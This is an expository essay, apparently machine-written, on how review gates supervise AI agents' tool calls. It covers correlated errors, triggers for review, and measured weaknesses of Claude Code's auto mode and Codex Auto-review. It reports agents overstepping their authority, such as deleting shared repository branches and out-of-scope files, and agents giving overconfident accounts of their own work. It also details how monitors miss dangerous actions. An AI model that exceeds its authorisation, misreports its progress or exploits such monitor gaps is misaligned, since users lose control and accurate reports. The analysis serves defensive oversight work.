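A second check helps most when its errors differ from the agent's. Suppose an agent requests 50 wrong calls, and its supervisor catches 90% of the mistakes that don't come from a misunderstanding they share. If they share no misunderstanding, 5 wrong calls get through. If 30 of the 50 come from a shared misunderstanding, the supervisor misses all 30 and 2 of the other 20, so 32 get through.

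More thinking by the same model may not remove a shared error. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that sources with specious numbers influenced three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B about as much as sources with plausible methods did, whether thinking was on or off. An agent that trusted a misleading report of test results could therefore trust it again when checking its own plan.

Using a different company's model helps less than one might expect. Tang found three questions that all eight models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, got wrong in every run. All nine models in the riddle study, from six developers, did worse on the altered riddles, presumably in part because they had learned from much of the same text. But some did worse than others, so a model like Gemini 3.1 Pro might catch many of the slips that Claude Opus 4.6 would miss.

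A check on an agent's action is most independent when it does not rely on the same information as the agent. Suppose a user asks an agent to deploy to staging, but a settings file wrongly labels the production server as staging. The agent reads the file and requests a deployment to the production server's address. If the agent checks the request against its rules in its own reasoning, it approves the request because the file labels that address as staging. A reviewing model that relies on the same file approves it too. A gate with its own list of production addresses blocks the request because it does not use the file.

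## What should trigger review: novelty, conflict or stakes

A gate with its own list of production addresses can protect production only because somebody decided beforehand that production matters. For everything else, the gate needs a rule for choosing which calls to send to a reviewer. Norman and Shallice's five conditions describe which tasks need supervision, but not how the supervisory system recognises them. Norman and Shallice wrote that people plan "when it is clear that no existing schemas are sufficient", but didn't explain what makes it clear. Capture errors are the hardest case, because the supervisory system would have to detect a problem in a process it isn't monitoring.

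### Conflict between responses

Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001), in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, found the same gap in most theories of control. They argued that unless a theory explains how the need for control is detected, control remains a homunculus that "just knows" when to step in. A complete theory would have to explain what triggers control, what adjusts its strength and what allows it to stop.

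"Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control" proposes that the brain monitors conflict, defined as the simultaneous activation of incompatible responses. The paper suggests that Norman and Shallice had implied something similar. Contention scheduling serves mainly to prevent conflict between schemas, so the supervisory system might step in when contention scheduling cannot settle a conflict efficiently.

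To measure conflict, Botvinick and colleagues used a formula that the physicist John Hopfield had introduced for the "energy" of a neural network:

E = −Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ·aⱼ·wᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of two responses, and wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between them, which is negative if they inhibit each other. For two responses with a connection strength of −1, the formula reduces to 2·a₁·a₂, so conflict is zero if only one response is active and greatest when both are fully active.

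Much of the evidence concerns the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. It is more active when the word and the ink colour conflict in the Stroop test, when people choose among several acceptable answers, and when they make mistakes under time pressure. Botvinick and colleagues added the conflict formula to three existing computer models of such tasks. In each model, conflict was higher in the condition that produces more activity in this region. They left the models' settings unchanged, so they could not have tuned them to get this result, although they chose models that shared their assumptions about how the mind works.

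They then let conflict strengthen control in further simulations, which reproduced several ways people adjust to a task. However, Blais, Robidoux and colleagues (2007) showed in *Item-Specific Adaptation and the Conflict-Monitoring Hypothesis* that the Stroop version could not reproduce one known effect, in which people adjust to each word separately, depending on how often it appears in a conflicting colour. A gate would have a similar weakness if one close decision made it stricter about every call. It would make more sense for the gate to become stricter about the command that caused the difficulty.

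### Why a confident habit raises no conflict

The table applies the formula to the earlier deployment example, with invented activations and an inhibition of −1.

| Situation | Production | Staging | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user wants staging, and the competition is close | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| The user wants staging, but the habit is very strong | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| The user wants production, as usual | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

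Production runs in all three cases. A gate that sent calls to review when conflict exceeded 0.5 would catch the first error but miss the second, which has the same score as a correct deployment. The formula measures how strongly the alternatives compete, so a habit strong enough to suppress the other alternatives produces a low score whether or not it is right.

Brain studies fit this account. When people thought of a verb for each noun on a list, the anterior cingulate was active at first. After several passes through the same list, researchers could no longer detect the activity, but a new list brought it back. The practised answers were acceptable, so the study shows that the activity fades with practice but not that people then overlook their errors.

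Errors in fast tasks produce an electrical signal in the brain, usually because the correct response becomes active just after the wrong one has started. The signal peaks about a tenth of a second after the muscles begin to move. In one experiment, people had to wait two seconds before responding, and their errors no longer produced the signal. Botvinick and colleagues explain that any competition between responses had probably ended by then. So even when conflict reveals an error, it may do so only after the action has begun, which is too late if an AI agent has made a call that deletes a database.

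For a language model, a rough equivalent of conflict is how evenly it divides probability among possible next tokens. Entropy, a standard measure of this, is 0.99 bits if the model gives "production" 55% and "staging" 45%, but only 0.14 bits at 98% and 2%. If a misleading settings file leads the model to strongly favor "production", the entropy is low and the deployment looks safe by this measure.

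### Four meanings of "novel"

Novelty seems easier to detect because a gate can compare each tool call with a log of earlier calls, though the result depends on which calls the log contains and which parts of them the gate compares. Let a = (command, parameters, target) be a tool call, H the log, and m the rule that selects which parts to compare. The call a is novel if H contains no call h for which m(h) = m(a).

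Suppose an agent has run the DELETE command 200 times to remove old records from a test database. A user who joined the project this morning asks it to clean up some old records, and the agent asks to run the same command on the customer database, which it has never accessed.

| Definition | Record | What the gate compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New to the model | The model's training data | The command | Familiar, since DELETE is a standard command |
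| New to this deployment | All calls on this project | The command | Familiar, after 200 uses |
| New to this user | Calls made for this user | The command | Novel, like everything else this user requests today |
| New only in its target | All calls on this project | The command, then the command with its target | Novel, because the command is familiar but the pair is not |

The last definition captures what is wrong with this call. The definition based on the user also flags it, but sends a newcomer's harmless requests to review too. The definition based on training data is the least practical, because a gate generally can't access that data. A low probability from the model is a poor substitute, since it may reflect unusual wording rather than an unusual action.

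The rule for comparing calls with the record matters as much as the record itself. Every call counts as novel if the rule includes a date that changes every day, and almost none do if it includes only the command's name. Comparing targets works well for databases but would also flag every new temporary folder.

None of these definitions covers a familiar call in an unfamiliar situation. An agent may have deleted old records from the customer database every Friday for a year, and this Friday the backup has failed. The command, parameters and target all match the log. A designer could add the state of the backup to the comparison, but only after realising that backups matter.

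### Routine and dangerous

Novelty and stakes are separate properties. The stakes of an action are how much loss it would cause if it went wrong and whether anyone could undo it. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Routine** | Running the test suite | Deleting old customer records every Friday |
| **Novel** | Drawing a chart with a library new to the project | Making the first payment through a new service |

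A gate triggered only by novelty sends the chart and the payment to review but lets the deletion through. It becomes no more likely to catch the deletion over time, because each uneventful Friday adds another matching entry to the log. Meanwhile, the possible loss stays the same or grows with the number of customers. Norman and Shallice's list avoids this mistake because it includes danger as a separate condition from novelty.

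A gate triggered only by stakes sends the deletion and the payment to review, which is a better use of a reviewer's time. It can often determine the stakes from the target and type of operation, without information about the model's state. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) describe systems that use risk tiers to grant or withhold whole classes of irreversible operations. They point out that a coarse but reliable tier may limit the worst harm when confidence estimates for individual actions are inaccurate.

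But someone has to assign the tiers, and they may misjudge a new action. For example, the chart library might upload its data to an outside server. Novelty is therefore most useful as a reason to distrust a low estimate of the stakes. A gate could treat an unclassified action as high-stakes until someone has reviewed it.

### The expected value of control

Sending every high-stakes call to review would still be wasteful if an error were almost impossible or review were very expensive. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, proposed that the brain weighs such considerations against each other. In their theory, conflict is only one sign that a task needs more control, along with slow responses, errors, negative feedback and pain. How much control to use also depends on what it would achieve and what it would cost:

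EVC(signal, state) = Σᵢ Pr(outcomeᵢ | signal, state)·Value(outcomeᵢ) − Cost(signal)

A control signal has an identity, such as "name the colour", and an intensity. The state includes the surroundings, the difficulty of the task and the person's motivation. For each possible signal, the formula multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results and subtracts the cost of control, which rises with intensity. The brain chooses the signal with the highest total. The formula includes a cost because people in experiments avoided tasks that demanded control, sometimes giving up a reward to do so.

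The value of an outcome includes what the person can do afterwards:

Value(outcome) = ImmediateReward(outcome) + γ·maxᵢ EVC(signalᵢ, outcome)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. This second formula helps explain why irreversible actions deserve more attention. If the agent deletes the wrong records, being able to restore them from a backup adds value to an otherwise bad outcome, and that value is lost if there is no backup.

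For a gate, the signal's identity could be the type of check, and its intensity could be how thorough the check is, from a fixed rule to a careful reading by a person. Higher stakes justify a more thorough check, just as higher pay for correct answers justifies more effort in the theory.

*Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* applies expected value of control theory to habits and presents it as a way to explain how they are controlled without a homunculus. On this account, people use control when their habitual response would not achieve the outcome they want. The rule is sensible, but something still has to estimate what the habit would achieve, and in a capture error that estimate is missing or wrong.

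Researchers also still disagree about what the anterior cingulate cortex does. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning reconciles surprise, value, and control in the anterior cingulate cortex* describes the computations behind the region's functions as still unclear. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* disputes the conclusion, drawn from an earlier experiment, that learning explained the region's activity better than control did. A gate can use the formula whichever side is right, because a designer can compare costs and benefits even if the brain doesn't.

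### When a review pays for itself

For a gate with a single kind of review, the comparison becomes simple. Let p be the probability that the action causes a loss, L the size of the loss, r the share of errors that review catches and c the cost of one review:

net value of review = p·L·r − c

The next table compares a routine action with a novel one, using invented numbers.

| | Routine action | Novel action |
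|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loss | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Size of the loss | $1,000,000 | $5 |
| Expected loss without review | $10 | $0.05 |
| Saved by a review that catches 90% of errors | $9 | $0.045 |
| Cost of the review | $1 | $1 |
| Net value of the review | $8 | −$0.955 |

The novel action is 1,000 times more likely to go wrong than the routine one, but reviewing it wastes almost a dollar each time. Reviewing the routine action is worth $8, even though it nearly always goes well. A gate that sends only novel actions to review makes the wrong choice in both cases.

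Lin and colleagues describe a similar rule from machine learning, where a model should hand a case to an expert if the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking. Under this rule the routine action should go to review, because its expected cost is $10 without review and $2 with it ($1 for the errors the reviewer would miss and $1 for the review). The novel action should go ahead without review, since reviewing it would raise the expected cost from 5 cents to just over a dollar.

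The calculation leaves out the cost of blocking harmless actions. Suppose each false block costs $200 in delay. If the reviewer blocks 1% of harmless actions, the net value of reviewing the routine action falls from $8 to about $6. At 5%, review loses about $2 per action. So even a gate that sends the right actions to review can do more harm than good if the reviewer is too cautious.

The probability of a loss is harder to estimate than the other numbers. With a possible loss of $1,000,000, review pays for itself as long as an error is more likely than 1 in 900,000. If an action has run n times without a failure, and the runs were independent and similar, we can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. To show that the rate is below 1 in 900,000, the team would need 2.7 million clean runs, or about 74 years at 100 runs a day. A year without an accident is therefore very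 weak evidence that a dangerous routine no longer needs review.

### Can agents tell when they need help?

A designer can often estimate L in advance from the target, but p changes from call to call. The agent's own uncertainty is an obvious basis for estimating p, and roboticists have used uncertainty to decide when a robot should ask a person for help. Lin and colleagues cite KnowNo, a 2023 system that did this with conformal prediction.

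Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of plausible options. The designers collect tasks with known answers and record the probability the model gives to each correct option. Suppose that probability was at least 0.15 in 90% of the tasks. For a new task, a robot using the model keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives 0.50 to picking up the plastic bowl, 0.40 to the metal bowl and 0.10 to the plate, the robot keeps both bowls as options and asks which one the person means. If only one option remains, it acts.

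With enough example tasks, the set will contain the correct option about 90% of the time if the new tasks resemble the old ones. But that rate is an average over all tasks, so the failures may be concentrated in the rare tasks where the habitual choice is wrong. If the robot gives the wrong bowl a score of 0.97, the set will contain only that bowl, and the robot will act without asking.

Recent agents are often this confident when they are wrong. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks and then had the same models review the results. On average, the reviewing agents overestimated the chance of success by a wide margin:

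| Model | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

A gate could correct for overconfidence if the models gave failures lower estimates than successes, but they barely did. Given one success and one failure, they gave the success the higher estimate between 51% and 58% of the time, where 50% is chance. Asking the reviewers to look for bugs helped somewhat. The share of failed tasks they gave at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%.

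Kaddour and colleagues also tested whether disagreement between models could serve as a warning. Before starting work, all three models predicted the same outcome, success or failure, for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When asked to look for problems, the models agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those shared predictions were correct. Agreement between models therefore doesn't prove that an action is safe, and neither does low conflict within a single model.

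Other studies found overconfidence during the task as well. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), eight models that control agents in physical or simulated surroundings first predicted almost complete success. They lowered their predictions as they worked but still overestimated the result at the end. In *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on AI research, one agent reported "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the standard method it was supposed to beat.

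Lin and colleagues measured how confident two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, were when they made their first error in household tasks, using a simulation that could identify each wrong step. Their average confidence in that action was about 85%, and at most one in ten of those attempts went on to succeed. The number of steps taken so far predicted failure better than the models' own forecasts, because failing attempts tended to run long. But when Gemini 3.1 Pro answered questions that required several searches, its forecasts distinguished success from failure better than the step count did, although they were too high at every step.

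Uncertainty can also get lost between steps. *LProp* (2026) points out that if a step passes on its result but not its uncertainty, later steps may treat a guess as a fact. For instance, an agent might guess that a server is for testing, write "test server" in its plan, and delete the server's data twenty steps later. A gate that checked confidence only at the deletion would miss the original uncertainty.

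### Predicting failure and knowing when to step in

Even a good forecast of failure may not show when to intervene. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Uncertainty to Action*, using two models on three sets of tasks. They returned to every step except the last in 1,864 runs, tried four kinds of help, including a prompt to reflect and an action written by a stronger model, and then let the agent finish. This gave them about 82,000 alternative endings to compare with the originals.

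On tasks involving simulated apps, a combination of 14 uncertainty measures ranked a failed run as more uncertain than a successful one up to 73% of the time. But no single measure reliably identified the step where help would do the most good. The best was the model's own estimate of how likely its output was to be true, and even its ranking of the steps was only weakly related to the benefit of stepping in. Intervening at a random step in runs that would have succeeded lowered average scores by up to 0.14 for one model and 0.32 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1.

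Li and colleagues therefore trained a monitor to predict how much an intervention would improve the result, and limited how often it could disturb successful runs. This is close to the expected value of control, since the monitor estimates the benefit of stepping in instead of the risk alone. It improved results in all 12 settings, by 1 to almost 26 percentage points, with an average of 7.8. The largest gains came from a version that waits until the run is over and then returns to an earlier step, which a deployed agent cannot do after deleting a customer's records. A version that intervened during the run improved results by up to about 19 points.

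Agents can also ask for help themselves. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five essential facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated person questions. The table shows the share of these facts that the agents asked about and the share of their questions that were relevant.

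| Model | Gaps found, database tasks | Relevant questions, database tasks | Gaps found, programming tasks | Relevant questions, programming tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 54.3% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 35.6% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 54.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14.0% | 55.3% | 23.5% | 56.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the facts, but only 39.3% when it had to ask for the missing ones. The GPT models often went ahead on a wrong assumption without noticing that anything was missing, and a conflict signal would also fail to detect this. The companies have since released newer models, and developers can train models to ask. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for relevant questions, it became better at both asking and solving the tasks.

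They also found that many gaps become visible only during the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the description of a database task but not explore the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. Reviewing an agent's plan before the first tool call is useful, but it therefore cannot replace later checks.

Better calibration would make agents' uncertainty more useful for choosing which moderate-stakes calls to review, but it would matter much less for the most dangerous calls. Suppose an agent is 99.99% sure that it has the right database, and its confidence is perfectly calibrated. If a mistake would cost $1,000,000, the expected loss is still $100, so a $1 review is worth having. A gate can reasonably add a review when an agent is unsure, but it should not skip the review of a call like this because the agent is confident.

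## A software gate in use: Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode selects tool calls for review by the type of tool, what the call can affect and the user's rules, not by the agent's confidence. A second model, the classifier, then decides whether the selected calls may run. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the mode began as a research preview on 24 March 2026 and became available to all users on 10 July. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that it would become the default on individual and team plans, and an update of 22 October extended this to most other Claude apps. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan.

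Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains which mistakes the gate is meant to catch. In one incident from the company's log, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. In another, an agent tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager, because the agent understood the goal but did more than the user would have approved. Anthropic also tuned the classifier to catch honest mistakes, such as taking a shared server for a test server. The mistaken deployment to production would be one of these.

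### Three tiers of tool calls

Auto mode sorts each call into one of three tiers:

1. **Safe tools and user rules.** Tools that only read or search run at once, and so do calls that match one of the user's narrow allow rules. Claude Code suspends very broad allow rules, such as one for every Python command, because they would let almost anything skip the classifier.
2. **Edits inside the project.** These also run at once, which saves time, and the user can review them later in the version history.
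3. **Everything else.** Shell commands, web requests, external tools and changes to files outside the project go to the classifier.

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug and release the new version to customers. The agent can read and edit the source file without review, and it can run the tests if the user has an allow rule for "npm test". The deployment goes to the classifier, which blocks deployments to production by default but can allow one that the user specifically requested.

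Letting edits inside the project skip the classifier assumes that each edit has little effect beyond the file it changes. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 software operations tasks and found that 36.8% of the actions that changed anything were such edits. When an agent had to clean up old files and the usual command was missing, it often edited the file that recorded the system's state instead, with much the same result. The current version sends changes to certain protected paths to the classifier, even inside the project.

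### A fast filter and a slower check

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it produces a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. Most calls pass this stage and run. If the first stage flags a call, the classifier receives the same input with a different final instruction and reasons in writing before it decides. Because only the final instruction changes, the program can reuse most of the computation from the first stage.

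Like Norman and Shallice's theory, this design reserves slow, deliberate control for the cases that seem to need it. But the reasoning stage can only clear calls that the filter has flagged. It never receives the calls the filter allowed, so it cannot catch a danger the filter missed.

Both stages use the same rules. Anthropic wrote one part of them, which users can't change. It covers how to work out what a command would really do and whether the user authorised it. Users can change the other three parts: which servers and services to trust, what to block, and which exceptions to make. The classifier checks the block rules first, then the exceptions, then the user's intent. For example, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the classifier should block the cancellation, because the job might belong to someone else.

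### What the classifier receives

The classifier receives the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and the project's written instructions. Anthropic withholds the agent's prose, because the agent might argue persuasively for a bad action, for instance by writing that the user had implicitly approved it. Anthropic also withholds tool output, because a file or web page might contain hostile instructions.

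The classifier did worse on overeager actions when Anthropic included the agent's prose and the tool outputs, perhaps because a longer record is harder to read and the agent's framing influences the decision. When the classifier received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Similarly, the monitor in Garforth and colleagues' robot treated every behaviour as an error when it had no access to the plan.

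Without tool outputs, the classifier often cannot check where a detail came from. If the agent asks to cancel job abc123, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found that ID in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* by having nine models judge the same recorded actions with and without tool outputs. Even when the request stated exactly which jobs the agent could cancel, the models approved 60% of the wrong cancellations without the outputs and 4% with them.

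Claude Code now fills part of this gap itself. When a command could discard unsaved changes to the code, Claude Code first checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier.

Unlike the supervisory system in the theory, auto mode's classifier usually has less information than the agent it supervises, but this also makes it more independent. A settings file that wrongly labels the production server as staging cannot mislead the classifier, because it never receives the file. But it still has to recognise the server. According to Anthropic, it treats a server as sensitive by default if the name contains "prod" or "production". This would not help with a numerical address, but an organisation can list its production servers instead.

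### Hard denials and the return to a person

A hard denial blocks an action whatever the user has asked for, and the built-in one covers sending code or secrets to outsiders. A soft denial covers destructive actions such as overwriting shared history, and the user can override it by describing the exact action. "Clean up the repo" is too general, but "force-push this branch" is specific enough. According to Anthropic, such an approval normally covers only one action.

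Even a hard denial can fail, because it is a rule in ordinary language that a model has to interpret. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a deny rule in the permission settings, which Claude Code applies before it runs the classifier.

Users can also rule out actions in conversation. If someone writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier should block deployments until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent judges that the condition has been met. This is close to Norman and Shallice's "mandated decision", which remains in force when the person is not attending to it. The software version is less durable because the classifier rereads the restriction from the conversation at each check, so the restriction is lost if Claude Code drops that message when shortening a long conversation.

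When the classifier blocks a call, the rejection message usually names the rule that the call matched. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to answer permission prompts again.

Chance alone would rarely produce three false blocks in a row. If each harmless call had a 0.4% chance of being blocked, independently of the others, there would be about a 1 in 16 million chance that three particular calls were all blocked. A run of three therefore suggests a common cause, such as an agent that keeps trying the same thing. Anthropic reports that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. The limit of 20 is easier to reach by chance, since about 5,000 harmless calls would produce that many false blocks.

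An automated run may have no person to take back control. In March, Claude Code ended such runs when they reached either limit. Now it refuses the action and lets the agent continue. If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the call. This avoids the failure in Sexton and Cooper's program, where a habitual answer got through when time ran out.

### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

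| | Harmless calls blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter followed by reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage cut false blocks by a factor of about 20, but it also cleared some dangerous actions the filter had flagged. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent.

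The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases, and a true rate anywhere from roughly 9% to 30% would fit the result. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The classifier may be worse at catching those.

Most of the gate's blocks can be mistaken even with a false-block rate of only 0.4%, because harmless calls are far more common than dangerous ones. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 calls are dangerous. With a miss rate of 17%, the gate stops about 8 of them and lets about 2 through. It also blocks 0.4% of the other 9,990 calls, which is about 40, so only about one block in six is correct. The table repeats the calculation for other proportions of dangerous calls.

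| Dangerous calls in 10,000 | Dangerous calls stopped | Dangerous calls let through | Harmless calls blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 40 | 68% |

The fast filter alone would stop about 9 of the 10 dangerous calls, but it would also block about 850 harmless ones. Adding the reasoning stage avoids about 810 of those false blocks but lets one more dangerous call through. If each false block costs a dollar in delay, the reasoning stage is worth adding as long as the average dangerous call would cause less than about $780 of damage. It is not worth adding when the calls put a customer database at risk, because the damage would exceed that amount.

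Auto mode makes the same trade-off between the two errors for every call that reaches the classifier. A designer could instead let the filter's verdict stand for the most serious kinds of call and send those calls to a person. Anthropic similarly still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Later tests

By August, Anthropic had more favourable results. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in a controlled test, far more than the paid human testers did. Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of those with manual approval, the agent had taken a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled test because users may have chosen different modes for different work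 and because a model graded the harm.

Outside firms also tested the gate against deliberate attacks. The classifier missed 12% of Apollo Research's attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. In another firm's test, all 720 attempts to hijack an agent through hostile content failed. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of coding agents, asked for more independent confirmation of that result.

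The independent tests of ordinary mistakes were much less favourable. Ji and colleagues chose tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the limits, such as which files the agent could delete, were not. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond those limits. Even among the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

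In November, Yang and colleagues used the same tasks to test newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and another coding agent, Qwen Code. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions its own agent proposed, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. The Claude Code result is based on only 24 actions, which the classifier judged inconsistently, approving 13, 10 and 16 of them in three rounds.

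These figures are consistent with Anthropic's 17%, because the study's tasks were deliberately ambiguous. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments. The answer key allowed it to delete only that user's files, but the request did not include this limit, and the checker approved deleting someone else's. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions in the study, 132 broke only rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs.

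Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request to state what the agent could change, and reran the checkers on the same actions.

| | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | Out-of-scope actions approved, limits stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | Authorised actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
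| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, whereas the reasoning stage had reduced one and increased the other. Using a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, appeared to cut Claude Code's misses from 10 to 1, but only because the model refused to answer in the reasoning stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. With Opus 5.5, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 harmless actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

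The low miss rates show how well the checkers work when someone has stated the limits completely. The high rates probably reflect vague requests more than ordinary use, though "clean up the old branches" is an ordinary request.

### What triggers review in auto mode

Norman and Shallice's five conditions apply to auto mode very unevenly.

| Condition in the theory | What auto mode does |
|---|---|
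| Planning | Does not review most plans, but checks the task before one agent delegates work to another |
| Troubleshooting | Does not become stricter after an error, but blocks some typical workarounds, such as switching off a safety check to make a deployment succeed |
| Novelty | Does not compare a call with earlier calls, but treats servers and services that nobody has listed as external |
| Danger | Sends calls to the classifier by type of tool and reach, and blocks many that are hard to undo |
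| Overcoming a habit | Blocks actions that the user has ruled out, as long as the message remains in the conversation |

Danger is by far the most important of the five. The classifier blocks an agent from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, but lets it delete a job it created a few minutes earlier. It also treats a push of code to the team's own repository differently from the same push to a public one.

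Novelty has little influence on whether auto mode reviews an action. One exception is that Claude Code asks the user the first time an agent tries to use its file tools to read a file outside the project. Otherwise, an agent can edit a file that is new to it without review, while its weekly deletion of customer records goes to the classifier every time unless an allow rule covers it. Auto mode therefore avoids the main weakness of a gate based on novelty.

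Other gates divide actions in similar ways without using a model. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing whose agents can edit files in the user's workflow and data folders. At the "approve" level of autonomy, they must ask before changing anything elsewhere, since the change might alter their own permissions. They must also ask before submitting a workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

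*Hedwig* (2026) describes a gate that is closer to Norman and Shallice's suggestion that thresholds fall with use. It learns from the user's past decisions. When a simulated user had approved 95% of requests, the gate stopped requiring approval for low-risk plans but still required review for security-sensitive files. Relaxing supervision with practice only where the stakes are low is a sensible compromise, but a test with simulated users cannot show how safe the gate would be with real ones.

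### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex reviews actions at the boundary of its sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the main triggers, including a command that needs wider permissions, a blocked network request, an edit outside the permitted folders and a visit to a new website. The website rule responds to novelty, while the others depend on how far the action reaches.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a snapshot from inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

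| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What runs without a model's review | Safe tools, calls under narrow allow rules, edits inside the project | Actions within the sandbox and policy |
| What the reviewing model receives | User messages, most tool calls, project instructions | User messages, relevant tool calls and their outputs, the agent's visible messages |
| Response to repeated denials | Returns to permission prompts after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the current turn after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
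| Company's false-block rate | 0.4% of harmless calls | 0.9% of the requests that users had approved |
| Company's miss rate for overeager actions | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of artificial cases |

The last two rows do not show which gate is better, because each company tested its gate on its own cases. Artificial dangers may be easier to recognise than real ones, as they were for Anthropic's classifier.

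Codex's reviewer has more information and can run its own read-only checks. It still approved the largest share of out-of-scope actions in Yang and colleagues' test, partly because it weighs authorisation against risk. In one round with the limits stated, it rated authorisation as low for 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. Its explanations for 15 of those 16 approvals described the action as reversible, limited or small.

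This is partly a difference in purpose. Trębacz and colleagues describe Auto-review as a way to prevent serious or irreversible harm, and by that standard a small unauthorised deletion may be acceptable. But a user who asked for a deployment to staging does not want one to production, even if somebody could roll it back.

Trębacz and colleagues also report that more powerful models were better at detecting both risk and the user's intention. But when Yang and colleagues replaced Codex's reviewer with a stronger model, its misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84. A better model can interpret a request more accurately but cannot reliably guess a limit that nobody has mentioned.

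### Checking authorisation at execution

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that may issue refunds until somebody withdraws its authority. The refund call looks identical before and after the withdrawal, so a rule that allows refunds would keep approving them. A gate therefore has to check the current permission as well as the call.

Haryanto, in *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI*, proposes a design in which fixed rules make this check just before the action takes effect. A responsible person writes a mandate that the agent cannot change. It contains the goal, constraints that a computer can test, guidance for unclear cases, an expiry date and the name of someone who decides exceptions. An action then goes through these steps:

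1. The agent proposes an action, names the mandate it falls under and cites its evidence.
2. A program tests the constraints against current data. It can allow the action, deny it or escalate it.
3. If the program allows the action, a second model compares it with the goal and the guidance. The model can make the decision stricter but can never overturn a denial.
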